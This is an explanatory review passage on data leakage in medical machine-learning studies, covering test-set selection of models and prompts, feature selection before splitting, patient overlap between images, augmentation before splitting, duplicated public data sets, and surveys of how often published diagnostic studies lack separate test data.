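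The broadest measurements come from Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, who compared many types of leakage on 2,047 tables from public collections, each with a two-class outcome. The median table had 1,901 rows and 18 features, and the largest had 946,799 rows. Roth analysed every table in pairs of runs, using five-fold cross-validation with the same folds and random seed. One run had no leak and the other had a single leak, so the difference between their AUCs measured that leak's effect on that table.

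Four of the leaks involved choosing something by its test score:

| Choice made by test score | Average increase in AUC |
|---|---|
| Best of 10 model configurations | 0.040 |
| Best of 10 random seeds | 0.045 |
| Best algorithm from a pool | 0.013 |
| When to stop training | 0.008 |

A configuration is an algorithm together with its hyperparameters. A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as which patients each tree in a random forest trains on. Different seeds give slightly different forests, but there is no reason to expect one seed to be better than another on new patients. The stopping time matters for models that learn in rounds. If a team checks the test score after each round and keeps the version that scores highest, it has used the test data to choose the model.

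The first two choices raised the AUC in 92% of the tables, and the choice of stopping time raised it in 76%. Roth had randomly split the tables into two halves, one for forming hypotheses and one for confirming them, and the effects were almost the same size in both.

However, part of the 0.040 gap is a real difference in quality that would persist on new patients. The leaky run took the best of ten configurations from a pool of random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees, while the clean run took one at random, and some configurations in the pool are better than others. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gap in a table of typical size, assuming that differences between seeds are pure luck and can be used to measure it. But the gap was still 0.035 in tables with 100,000 rows, where luck has almost no effect. If real differences account for that 0.035, they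 could well make up more than a tenth of the gap in smaller tables.

The figure for seeds is also uncertain. In a second experiment, on 1,965 of the tables, choosing the best of ten seeds raised the AUC of random forests by only 0.016, and choosing the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing, because it gives the same model whatever the seed. In a separate control test, the AUC of a random forest had a median standard deviation of 0.0027 across seeds. By the calculation above, choosing the best of ten would then add about 0.004 on a typical table. The 0.045 is hard to reconcile with these results, and 0.016 looks like the safer figure for random forests.

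The increase was 0.013 whether the pool held 1, 5 or 11 algorithms. Roth attributes the lack of growth to the strong correlation between the algorithms' scores. That could explain why the increase was no larger with 11 algorithms than with 5. But a team with one algorithm has nothing to choose from, so some other difference between the two runs must have produced the increase in that case. That difference may also have contributed to the increases with 5 and 11 algorithms.

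### How the effect changes with sample size

In another experiment, Roth cut the tables down to set sizes and repeated the first two comparisons:

| Rows | Choosing a configuration | Choosing a seed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.115 | 0.137 |
| 200 | 0.068 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 |

As tables get larger, the gain from choosing a random seed nearly vanishes, as expected if it comes from luck, while the gain from choosing a configuration levels off. Better configurations remain better no matter how many rows a table has.

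The exact shape of the decline is less reliable. The effect of luck should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows, which would reduce the gain from choosing a seed from 0.137 at 50 rows to about 0.022 at 2,000. Roth measured 0.059 at 2,000 rows but only 0.007 at 5,000. The results up to 2,000 rows come from 239 tables and those above 2,000 from 152 larger tables, so the change of tables may explain part of the drop.

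Boulesteix and Strobl saw a related effect when they drew smaller samples from the colon data, keeping the correct diagnoses. The lowest error among the 124 classifiers stayed at about 12% to 13% even with only 60% of the patients, although classifiers normally make more errors when they have fewer patients to learn from. Each classifier got worse, but the scores also varied more, which made the luckiest one look better, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

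Roth's figures may not apply to diagnostic research. Most of the tables are tidy academic benchmarks rather than medical records, and none of the experiments used images or free text. Roth alone chose the tables, designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and also develops software meant to prevent such leaks. The study is better evidence for the general pattern that selection matters most in small data sets than for any single number, because the theory and the earlier experiments also predict that pattern.

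### Cut-offs and performance measures

Roth did not test the choice of cut-off between positive and negative results, but a simple calculation illustrates its effect. If a team fixes the cut-off in advance, a useless model is right, on average, for 50% of the same 25 diseased and 25 healthy patients. If the team instead tries every possible cut-off on these patients and reports the best result, the average accuracy is 58%.

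With the cut-off above the highest score, the model calls everyone healthy and is right for 25 of the 50 patients. Lowering the cut-off past one patient at a time adds a correct answer if that patient is diseased and removes one if the patient is healthy. Because the scores are random, the number of correct answers rises and falls unpredictably, returning to 25 when the model calls everyone diseased. The best cut-off is where this number peaks, which averages about 29, or 58%. With 250 patients in each group, the best accuracy averages 53%.

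Choosing the cut-off that scores best on the test patients also inflates reported accuracy, but less than choosing the best of many models does, because neighbouring cut-offs give nearly every patient the same result. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a paper can report an AUC that isn't inflated alongside a sensitivity and specificity that are too high, from the same test patients. A team can avoid this by setting the cut-off on the tuning data.

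Researchers can also choose the performance measure after seeing the results. On 100 of the tables, Roth compared logistic regression with random forests using six common measures, including the AUC, accuracy and sensitivity. On 31 of them, which model scored better depended on the measure.

### Prompts for language models

In many recent medical studies, researchers use a large language model that another organisation trained and write only the prompt, the text that instructs the model. Because they train nothing, they may not see a need for separate tuning data. But if they try several prompts on the test cases and report the best result, they have tuned on those cases. *Evidence-based AI* (2026) argues that researchers should treat the prompt, the settings for retrieving documents and the steps that process the model's answers as part of the model. It warns that developers often revise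 prompts on small, convenient sets of cases and then test on similar or even overlapping ones.

The choice of prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested the medical language model MedGemma on 4,183 questions from one collection and 1,000 from another. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy by 5.7% compared with asking for a direct answer. Including worked examples in the prompt lowered it by 11.9%. With thousands of questions, gaps this large are mostly not due to chance, so a team would be right to pick the better prompt.

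Luck affects the best score much more when there are few cases. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 36 cases, and the model would answer 70% of new cases correctly with any of the prompts. If the mistakes were independent, the best prompt would score about 81% on average. In practice, the same model will often fail on the same cases whatever the prompt, so the inflation would be smaller.

*Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* (2026) tested several models' treatment decisions on 36 written patient scenarios. The researchers had tried an earlier prompt on ten of these scenarios and revised it based on the answers. They fixed the final prompt before the formal test but kept the ten scenarios in the test set. They disclosed the overlap and repeated the main analysis on the other 26. They revised the prompt to remove ambiguities, not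 to raise a particular model's rank. This probably limits the bias, but the ten scenarios are still not independent test cases.

Other teams chose prompts on one set of cases and measured accuracy on another. *Using Open-Source Large Language Models to Identify Access to Germline Genetic Testing* (2025), a study of veterans with breast cancer, compared three styles of prompt, with and without worked examples, on a separate development set. *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions* (2026), a psychology study, searched for good prompts with a program, which can test far more of them than a person would. The researchers ran the search on only one of their seven data sets and fixed the prompts before testing them on the other six.

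Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* for a task outside diagnosis, picking out relevant papers for a medical review. They refined their prompts on 1,045 records, aiming to find every relevant one, and then tested them on 11,939 others. The model found 91% of the records that human reviewers had kept after reading titles and abstracts. In two later updates of the review, it found the only such record in one and 58% of the 12 in the other. It missed none of the papers that the reviewers finally included.

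Readers often cannot tell how a team arrived at its prompt. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. Only 101 gave their prompts in full, and 64 gave none. Even a complete prompt does not show how many others the researchers tried and discarded. Only 56 studies stated how many times they ran each query. This matters because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so reporting the best of several runs is much like reporting the best of several random seeds.

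## How can a study split its data and still test on data it has already used?

A team that reports the best of several test scores has used its test patients to choose that score. Test patients can also influence a model before anyone has scored it, through steps the team regards as data preparation. The best-studied of these is choosing features using data from all patients, then splitting the patients into training and test sets.

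### The order of the steps

The hospital team can pick its ten proteins before or after it sets the test patients aside:

| Step | Wrong order | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick the ten proteins that differ most between the diseased and the healthy among all 200 patients | Set 40 patients aside |
| 2 | Set 40 patients aside | Pick the ten proteins that differ most among the other 160 |
| 3 | Train the model on the other 160 | Train the model on the same 160 |
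| 4 | Test it on the 40 | Test it on the 40 |

If the team picks the proteins before setting aside the 40 test patients, those patients influence the choice, and a calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that none of the 500 proteins has anything to do with the disease, and that their levels are independent and normally distributed. The average levels in the 40 diseased and the 160 healthy patients will still differ slightly by chance. For the ten proteins that differ most, the gap averages about 0.47 standard deviations. Because these gaps were calculated from all 200 patients, including the 40 later set aside for testing, the test patients will on average show the same gaps in the same directions.

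If the model adds up the ten protein levels, subtracting those that run lower in diseased patients, its AUC on the test patients averages about 0.85. If the team instead picks the proteins using only the 160 training patients, the AUC on the test patients averages 0.5, which is the model's true AUC.

When the steps are done in the wrong order, this model's AUC averages 0.85 on both the training and test patients, so comparing the two scores won't reveal the overfitting. Repeating the split doesn't help either, because every new test group comes from the same 200 patients.

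The bias grows with the number of candidate features and shrinks with the number of patients. With 5,000 useless proteins instead of 500, the AUC on the test patients would average about 0.91. With 500 proteins but 2,000 patients, it would average 0.63.

Cross-validation has the same weakness. If the team picks the ten proteins using all 200 patients and then cross-validates, the patients in every test fold have already influenced the choice, so chance patterns in their data can inflate the score. If the team uses nested cross-validation, which picks the proteins again from each fold's training data, it will usually get a different list for each fold. The average score then describes the whole procedure, including the picking, rather than any one list.

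### Two or three genes for cancer

Around 2000, several groups studying gene expression reported that two or three genes were enough to tell tumours from normal tissue, or one type of leukaemia from another, with few or no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed that such error rates were too low because the groups had chosen the genes using data that included the test samples.

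Ambroise and McLachlan used two public data sets. One had 2,000 genes from 62 colon samples, which Boulesteix and Strobl later used too, and the other had 7,129 genes from 72 samples of two types of leukaemia. They first repeated a published approach that starts with no genes and keeps adding the one that most improves a simple linear rule. They judged each addition by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one sample at a time, and their error rates matched the published ones. The group that published the approach had also split the samples at random into training and test sets 200 times, but it kept the genes it had chosen using all the samples, including those in the test sets.

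| | Genes chosen on all samples, leave-one-out error | Genes chosen on all samples, error over 200 random splits | Genes chosen afresh in each of ten folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5% | 10.7% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia | 0% | 0% | about 5% |

The figures for genes chosen on all samples come from three-gene models, while the 15% comes from models with more than seven genes. Even the corrected figures may be slightly too low because Ambroise and McLachlan had first used all the samples to cut each data set to 400 genes, to save computing time.

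In another experiment, they set half of the colon samples aside before doing anything else. They trained a support vector machine on the remaining 31, starting with all 2,000 genes and repeatedly dropping the least useful. Across 50 such splits, the average error on the half set aside was lowest, at 17.5%, with 26 genes. Ten-fold cross-validation within the training half gave nearly the same error, as long as they repeated the gene selection in every fold.

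They then shuffled the colon diagnoses 20 times, so that the genes could not predict them, and selected genes for each shuffled version. The leave-one-out error averaged close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, the error was between 40% and 45%, roughly what guessing would give.

The bootstrap can also correct for gene selection, but it needs some care with models that fit their training data perfectly. Each round draws a new data set from the original samples, repeats the gene selection on it, and tests the resulting model on the samples that the draw left out. The error on these samples, B, tends to be somewhat too high, because a draw contains only about 63% of the distinct samples. An older correction therefore mixes it with the apparent error, A, which is too low:

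estimated error = 0.368 × A + 0.632 × B.

For a useless model with A = 0 and B = 0.45, this gives 0.28, which makes the model look far better than guessing. Ambroise and McLachlan used a later version, the .632+ estimator, which gives B more weight the more the model overfits. It compares the gap between A and B with the largest gap one could expect. If G is the error that the model would have if features and diagnoses were unrelated, then

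R = (B − A) / (G − A), and the weight on B is 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × R).

With G = 0.46, R is 0.98, the weight on B is 0.99, and the estimated error is 0.44.

Six of the 62 colon samples may have had the wrong diagnosis. When Ambroise and McLachlan deleted them, the selection bias almost vanished. They thought this unsurprising, since a rule will make few errors with any set of genes once the difficult samples are gone. The bias caused by the same mistake can therefore range from large to almost none, depending on the data set.

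### Psychiatric diagnosis from brain recordings

An elaborate selection procedure can make the fault harder to see. One study of depression used electrodes on the scalp to record patients' brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) and predict who would respond to the drug escitalopram. The study had 6,424 features. To choose among them, the researchers drew a random 80% of the patients 100 times. In each draw, they tested whether each feature differed between responders and non-responders, and gave it a vote if it did. They kept the features with the most votes and cross-validated a classifier on them.

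The procedure resembles cross-validation because each draw left out a fifth of the patients, but over 100 draws, every patient's data influenced which features were chosen. In *Inflated prediction accuracy of neuropsychiatric biomarkers caused by data leakage*, Shim, Lee and Hwang (2021) measured how this affects the score. They ran the voting procedure both on all the data and inside each fold of a ten-fold cross-validation, with two kinds of classifier and five thresholds for the number of votes.

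On 6,424 artificial features, some with a weak signal, a support vector machine averaged 80% accuracy when features were selected by voting on all the data before splitting it into folds. Correctly voting inside the folds gave 59%. The gap was widest at the loosest threshold, which let in about 44 features. Accuracy there was 83% when voting came before the split and 50%, the level of chance, when it came after.

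Shim and colleagues also used real EEG recordings from 58 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 58 healthy people. Their 5,940 features measured how synchronized the signals from each pair of 45 electrodes were in six frequency bands. When they chose features using everyone's data, accuracy averaged 77% for the support vector machine and 80% for the other classifier, compared with 68% for both when they chose features inside the folds. The feature lists from the two procedures overlapped by less than 30%.

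The drop was about 10 percentage points for the real recordings and about 20 for the artificial data, although the numbers of features were similar. Shim and colleagues did not reanalyse the depression study, and they stressed that their results do not prove its accuracy was too high.

### Leaks that do much harm and leaks that do little

A larger experiment on brain scans shows why the size of the effect varies so much. The researchers used four collections of scans from young people, with between about 400 and 8,000 participants each. They predicted a person's age, score on a reasoning test, and attention problems from connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together. Each model used the 5% of connections most closely related to the outcome and was scored by the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

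In the smallest collection, choosing the connections on everyone instead of inside the folds had these effects:

| Predicted outcome | Chosen inside the folds | Chosen on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Brain connectivity in these scans did not predict attention problems, but the leak made it appear to predict them as well as it predicted reasoning. Many connections have a real and strong relation to age, so the selection finds them no matter which participants it uses. For attention problems, there was little to find except chance correlations, and the leak carried those into the test folds. The inflation was smallest in the dataset of nearly 8,000 people, as expected from the calculation with the hospital's proteins.

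Other leaks the researchers tested inflated the results little or not at all. Studies often adjust for slight differences between scanners at different sites before modelling. Making this adjustment on all participants together, rather than on the training data alone, changed the correlations by no more than 0.01, probably because the adjustment doesn't use the outcomes. Splitting siblings between the training and test data raised the correlations by at most 0.02, or at most 0.04 in a sample made up entirely of twins. Removing the influence of background variables from all participants' data together lowered the correlations by up to 0.09.

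These are averages, and a small study's result can fall far from them. In samples of 100 people from the largest collection, a single run predicting reasoning with relatives on both sides of the split scored anywhere from 0.34 below to 0.25 above the clean run.

When the signal is weak, feature selection can account for an entire published result. A 2017 paper reported that brain scans could identify young people with suicidal thoughts. Other researchers removed the leak in its feature selection and found that the model had no predictive power. The paper, which by then had more than 250 citations, has been retracted.

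### Scans, proteins and a pancreatic gene panel

Radiomics computes numerical features such as shape and texture from medical images, and it easily produces more features than there are patients. Gidwani, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Inconsistent Partitioning and Unproductive Feature Associations Yield Idealized Radiomic Models*, looked for flaws in published radiomics studies and reproduced the common ones with random features modelled on public data sets. Failing to keep training and test data apart throughout the analysis inflated accuracy to 1.4 times its proper value, which would turn 50% into 70% for a two-way diagnosis with equal groups. Correcting the flaws lowered the AUC to nearly 0.5.

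Random features are the worst case. In ten public radiomics data sets with real features, choosing the features before cross-validation raised the AUC by up to 0.15 and accuracy by up to 17 percentage points. *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers*, a 2026 study that predicted which people with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's disease, found a modest effect. Its panel of blood or spinal-fluid proteins had an AUC of 0.737 when features were selected inside the folds and 0.773 when they were selected using everyone's data.

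A gain of that size can still exceed the differences a study sets out to measure. *BIMS-GA* (Saeheaw, 2026) searched for a panel of 20 genes that distinguishes pancreatic tumours from other pancreatic tissue, using 69 tumour samples and 61 others. A statistical test first narrowed 15,960 genes to 300. A genetic algorithm then searched those 300 by repeatedly recombining and altering candidate panels and keeping the best. Panels scored higher for diagnostic accuracy, for predicting survival and for containing genes whose proteins are known to interact.

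On the full data, the final panel had an AUC of 0.942. Saeheaw then repeated the narrowing and the search inside every training portion of a nested cross-validation and pooled the predictions for the left-out samples, which gave an AUC of 0.886. Some of the difference may come from the pooling, since the search scored panels by averaging the AUCs of separate folds. Under the nested procedure, the new method and 14 competing ones had AUCs between 0.877 and 0.900. The two ways of testing the new method therefore differed by 0.056, more than twice the 0.023 difference between the best and worst of the 15 methods.

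*Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, a systematic review, found that every reviewed study that selected features included test data in the selection.

### Several images of one patient

A test image can also resemble a training image too closely because both come from the same patient. Two slices of one brain scan share the patient's anatomy, the scanner and the position of the head. A model that has learned to recognise these features can give the right diagnosis without recognising the disease.

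If a study splits images at random, nearly every test image will have such a sibling in the training data. Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, give the formula. If a patient has k images and each one goes to the test set with probability q, the chance that a test image has at least one sibling in training is

1 − q^(k−1).

With a fifth of the images in the test set, this is 80% for patients with two images and 99.8% for patients with five.

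How much the overlap inflates the score varies widely. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which a network diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from slices of brain scans. Its accuracy was 94% when they split the slices at random and 66% when they kept each person's slices together. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) found a much smaller effect when detecting a form of leukaemia in 10,661 images of blood cells from 73 people. The AUC was 0.920 with a random split and 0.880 with a split by person, and a second classifier showed the same gap of 0.04. Both classifiers used features from a network that had never trained on these images. Albzour suspects that the overlap would inflate the score more for a network trained on the images,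 but did not test this.

Ghosh and colleagues found both a small and a large effect in cervical smear screening. The public data sets consist of pictures of single cells cut from much larger microscope images. In one set, with about four cells from each microscope field, splitting by cell instead of by field raised accuracy from 96.2% to 97.1%. In another, with about 29 cells per slide, splitting by cell instead of by slide raised it from 78.4% to 90.5%.

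Part of such a gap could be legitimate, because a random split draws training cells from more fields, and more varied training data could make a better model. Ghosh and colleagues checked this in the set with the smaller gap by holding the number of training cells constant. Including siblings of the test cells raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while drawing the training cells from 43% more fields, without siblings, did not raise it. They did not repeat this on the other set, so the cause of its 12-point gap is less certain. Neither data set identifies patients, and a patient may have contributed several fields or slides, so even the lower scores may be somewhat inflated.

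Published studies with leaks between training and test data also tend to report higher accuracy than those without, though the studies differ in other ways too. *More slices, less truth*, a 2022 study of heart scans, notes that papers with randomly chosen test images usually report accuracies above 95%, while those with separate test patients report 60% to 90%. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (2026) found a median accuracy of 97% for analyses with leaks in the splitting or feature selection, and 86% for those without.

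### Copies made before the split

Researchers often enlarge a small data set by adding altered copies of its cases, a method called augmentation. This is a legitimate way to improve training, but making the copies before splitting the data can inflate the test score.

Lee, Cheon and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Risk of data leakage in estimating the diagnostic performance*, using one-minute EEG recordings from 77 people with PTSD and 58 without. They cut each recording into shorter segments, treated each segment as a case, and trained a small neural network. They split the segments in two ways, either keeping each person's segments together or dividing them at random.

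| Segment length | Split by person | Split by segment | Split by segment, with segments overlapping by 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds (uncut) | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.4% |
| 20 seconds | 79.8% | 93.5% | 99.9% |
| 5 seconds | 78.7% | 98.1% | 99.8% |

With uncut recordings, each person supplies one case, so all three procedures are equivalent and give the same scores. The gap appears once one person supplies several cases. The scores are then not perfectly comparable, because the split by person counts people rather than segments, and a person counts as correct only if the network classifies more than 60% of that person's segments correctly. A second, deeper network gained only 5 to 7 percentage points from splitting by segment when the segments did not overlap.

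Test data can also leak into training through artificial cases that combine data from more than one patient. The Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE) balances a data set by creating new cases of the rarer kind, each a mixture of two similar real ones. One public collection of electrical recordings from the womb has 38 from pregnancies that ended in preterm birth and 262 from others. Balancing it takes 224 artificial preterm cases, about six for every real one. If the researchers split the data afterwards, most preterm cases in the test set are mixtures of recordings that may also be in the training set, and the training set contains mixtures made from the real preterm cases in the test set.

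Many studies reported near-perfect predictions of preterm birth from these recordings. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) traced such results to balancing the data before splitting it, and reproduced several of them. According to *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023), the researchers reproduced 11 papers in all and concluded that this mistake most likely caused the high scores.

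After such a mistake, a model can score lower on separate data for reasons other than the leak. *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?* (2023) discusses a breast cancer study that tripled most of its cancer images before splitting the data. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, was 86.4% on the contaminated test set and 77.1% on 30 separate patients. But the average of sensitivity and specificity fell only from 85.3% to 84.6%. The tripling had raised the share of cancer images in the test set, and F1 rises with that share even if the model is no better, so the leak probably explains little of the drop in F1.

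### Duplicates in public data sets

A study can contain duplicates even if its team made none, because public data sets can overlap. Saeheaw had planned to use a second public data set, with 90 samples, but found that all 90 were already in the first under different accession numbers. Combining the two would have counted those samples twice. In the experiment on brain connectivity, repeating 20% of the participants raised the correlation for attention problems by 0.28, but for age by only 0.04.

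Some public data sets come with a ready-made split in which the test set overlaps with the training set. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* (2022) examined several versions of a widely used collection of eye scans. In one version, 92% of the test set overlapped with the training set, while a later version had no overlap. Networks scored lower on the later version. The published studies that used the earlier split or a random split of images all reported accuracies above 95%.

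Duplicates do not always raise the score, however. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found that 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) in the most widely used public collection of brain-tumour scans had a near-identical copy in the training set. They trained nine kinds of network and scored each with and without those test images. Removing the images raised the average accuracy across classes by 0.9 percentage points. The best network scored 95.0% either way.

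The duplicates may have been no easier than the other images, or the training may have been too short for the networks to memorise individual images. Either way, the 95% is not trustworthy, because the remaining images had other problems. Of the 201 test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to their original patients, 192 had another slice from the same patient in the training set. The tumour-free images also came from a different source than the tumour images. A program that read only file properties, such as size and compression settings, distinguished images with tumours from those without with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 98.9% for the best network.

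Overlap between collections can also invalidate external validation. About 83% of a second public set of brain-tumour scans is contained in the first, so a team that trains on the first and tests on the second is mostly testing on images it trained on.

### Cases that a large model has already seen

Many teams now start from a large model trained by someone else, which may already have learned from the team's test cases. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, looked for this overlap in models that answer questions about microscope slides of tumours. Most of the training sets and benchmarks in this field draw on the same public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, whose labels identify each patient and hospital.

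Training sets often included nearly all of a benchmark's patients. One large training set contained 92.3% of the patients in a leading benchmark and all of the patients in another. Papers still presented results on such benchmarks as "zero-shot", meaning the model had no training for the test. Another training set shared no patients with its benchmark, but every test patient came from a hospital that also supplied training patients, so the benchmark cannot substitute for external validation.

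It is less clear how much the overlap raised the scores. Zhang and colleagues tested one published model on a benchmark that included some patients from the model's training data. In all four subsets they report, accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points higher for those patients than for the others. But the largest gap, 7.5 points, has a margin of error of about 27 points because only 14 cases in that subset were outside the training data. The subsets also share cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

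Comparing scores across models also doesn't show whether patient overlap raises accuracy. The model with the highest accuracy on that benchmark, 89.6%, had 92.3% of the test patients in its training data. But another model reached 81.2% with no known patient overlap, and a third scored only 46.5% with 94.3% overlap.

Zhang and colleagues could check only the training stage whose data are public. Developers rarely disclose the images they used in earlier stages, so a team that keeps its own training and test patients completely separate may still be testing on cases that its starting model was trained on. The team can rule this out by testing on cases that have never been public or that date from after the model's training.

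## How common is the problem in diagnostic research?

The share of studies with no separate test data ranges from about 1 in 80 to more than half across published reviews, in which researchers collect the studies on a topic and check each one's methods. Much of this variation is probably due to differences in the diseases and years the reviews cover, how their studies were chosen and which faults were counted.

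### Six medical journals in 2008

In *Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research*, Bouwmeester, Zuithoff and colleagues (2012) reviewed 71 studies from the 2008 issues of six leading general medical journals. Each study used two or more variables to predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. In 51 of them, the researchers only looked for factors linked to an outcome, and few measured how accurately those factors predicted it. Another 14 studies developed a model. Only 5 of the 14 had any internal validation, and most of the 14 gave results only for the patients used to build the model.

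These figures are weak evidence about diagnosis. Only 5 of the 71 studies were diagnostic, and only one of those developed a model.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite this review for a different number, 27 of 71 papers with no split between training and test data. The 27 looks like a percentage copied as a count, because Bouwmeester and colleagues list apparent performance for 18 of 66 studies, which is 27%. The number of studies without a test may be even lower than 18, since a study could report both apparent performance and a proper validation.

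### Kapoor and Narayanan's list

The figure of 27 appears in a running list of papers about leakage on *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a Princeton University web page by Kapoor and Narayanan. As of May 2024, the list had 41 entries from 30 fields, and the errors they describe affected 648 papers.

The total of 648 papers shows that leakage is widespread, but it is not a rate. Kapoor and Narayanan list only reviews that found errors, and for 21 of the 41 entries they do not give the number of papers checked. About 250 of the 648 papers come from fields outside medicine and biology, including 156 from law. Only 14 entries mention a missing train-test split.

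These are the main medical entries, apart from the 2008 journals, that give both numbers:

| Field and year of the survey | Papers checked | Papers with a fault | Faults counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical epidemiology, 2019 | 71 | 48 (68%) | Feature selection on training and test data together |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 (53%) | No split; pre-processing on both sets together |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 (15%) | Related cases in the training and test sets |
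| COVID-19 imaging, 2021 | 62 | 16 (26%) | No split; duplicates; unrepresentative data |
| Medicine, 2021 | 24 | 21 (88%) | Feature selection on both sets; related cases; unrepresentative data |
| Radiomics, 2022 | 50 | 39 (78%) | No split and four other faults |
| Medicine, 2023 | 65 | 27 (42%) | No split |
| Medicine, 2024 | 15 | 3 (20%) | No split |

Poldrack and colleagues surveyed neuropsychiatry, Roberts and colleagues surveyed COVID-19 research, and Gidwani and colleagues surveyed radiomics. All three surveys group missing test data with other faults, so the list does not show how many of their 53, 16 and 39 papers had no test data.

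Only the last two rows count missing splits alone. Their results, 42% and 20%, may not reflect a real difference, because the 20% comes from only 15 papers and has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 45%.

### A random sample of machine-learning studies

*Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a fair cross-section. The reviewers searched for medical machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019, drew a random tenth of the nearly 25,000 results, and found 152 qualifying studies. Of these, 58 had a diagnostic model and 94 had a prognostic one, which predicts a future outcome. The reviewers assessed one model per study with PROBAST, the checklist that PROBAST+AI later extended.

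One PROBAST question is whether the researchers accounted for overfitting and optimism. The reviewers answered yes for 76 models and no for 59, and found too little information to judge the other 17. From this random sample, they estimated that the share of "no" answers in the wider literature was 39% (95% confidence interval 31% to 47%).

It is less clear how many of the 59 had no test data. Andaur Navarro and colleagues write that only half of the studies examined overfitting by splitting the data, cross-validating or bootstrapping, which suggests that the rest did none of these. But they also class 132 of the 152 as "model development with internal validation". The 59 is therefore best read as a count of models whose developers handled overfitting badly, whether they had no test or an inadequate one.

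The sample also omits a large part of diagnostic research. The reviewers excluded models that read images or signals and models that used only genetic or molecular markers.

### Diagnosis from images and sounds

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 studies that compared deep learning with doctors at reading medical images. Most of the studies had some kind of test. In 35, the researchers tested the model on a separate dataset from another place or period. Another 37 used internal validation, and 29 of those split their data.

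This sample probably looks better than imaging research as a whole, because a comparison with doctors requires a set of images for the doctors to read. The reviewers did not count how many teams had used their test images for tuning, but they rated 58 of the 81 studies at high risk of bias. The handling of overfitting was among the main weaknesses.

Several later reviews focus on whether test data were truly separate. *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* (2021) found at least three studies that had selected features using the whole sample, and several others that did not make clear how they had selected them.

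*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* graded 44 studies by their risk of leakage. Six were at high risk, for example because the researchers had split the data by brain slice instead of by person, or had held no data out. One of them, by Yoshida and colleagues, reported an accuracy above 96% without a held-out set. Another 27 were at low risk, and the remaining 11 described their methods too vaguely to judge.

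Missing test sets were more common in research on children's lung sounds. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, reviewed 41 studies of models that detect abnormal sounds, such as wheezing, or diagnose lung disease. They rated 11 studies at high risk of bias in model testing, mainly because the studies had no independent test set. They accepted cross-validation if no child's recordings were in both the training and the test data. If a study did not describe its test set, they marked the risk as unknown.

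Other reviewers could not tell whether studies had split their data by patient, so that each patient's images stayed on one side of the split. *Breast Cancer Detection Using Infrared Thermography* (2025), a survey of models for detecting tumours in heat images, has a table column for possible leakage, with a question mark wherever a paper does not state how it handled this. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) notes that most of the studies it covers did not explicitly report splitting by patient.

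In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a small camera that takes long runs of nearly identical pictures of the gut. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy* (2026) warns that, in most of the studies reviewed, pictures from the same patient may be in both the training and test sets.

Brain imaging has the most favourable result. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage, and nearly all of the 91 described their training, tuning and test data. However, the ratings rely on what the studies reported, and some gave few details of pre-processing or feature selection.

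### Surgical bleeding and drug-resistant infections

*Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies that predicted heavy blood loss during an operation, and reports that 12 of them had an independent test set. These studies concern prediction rather than diagnosis, but the methods are the same.

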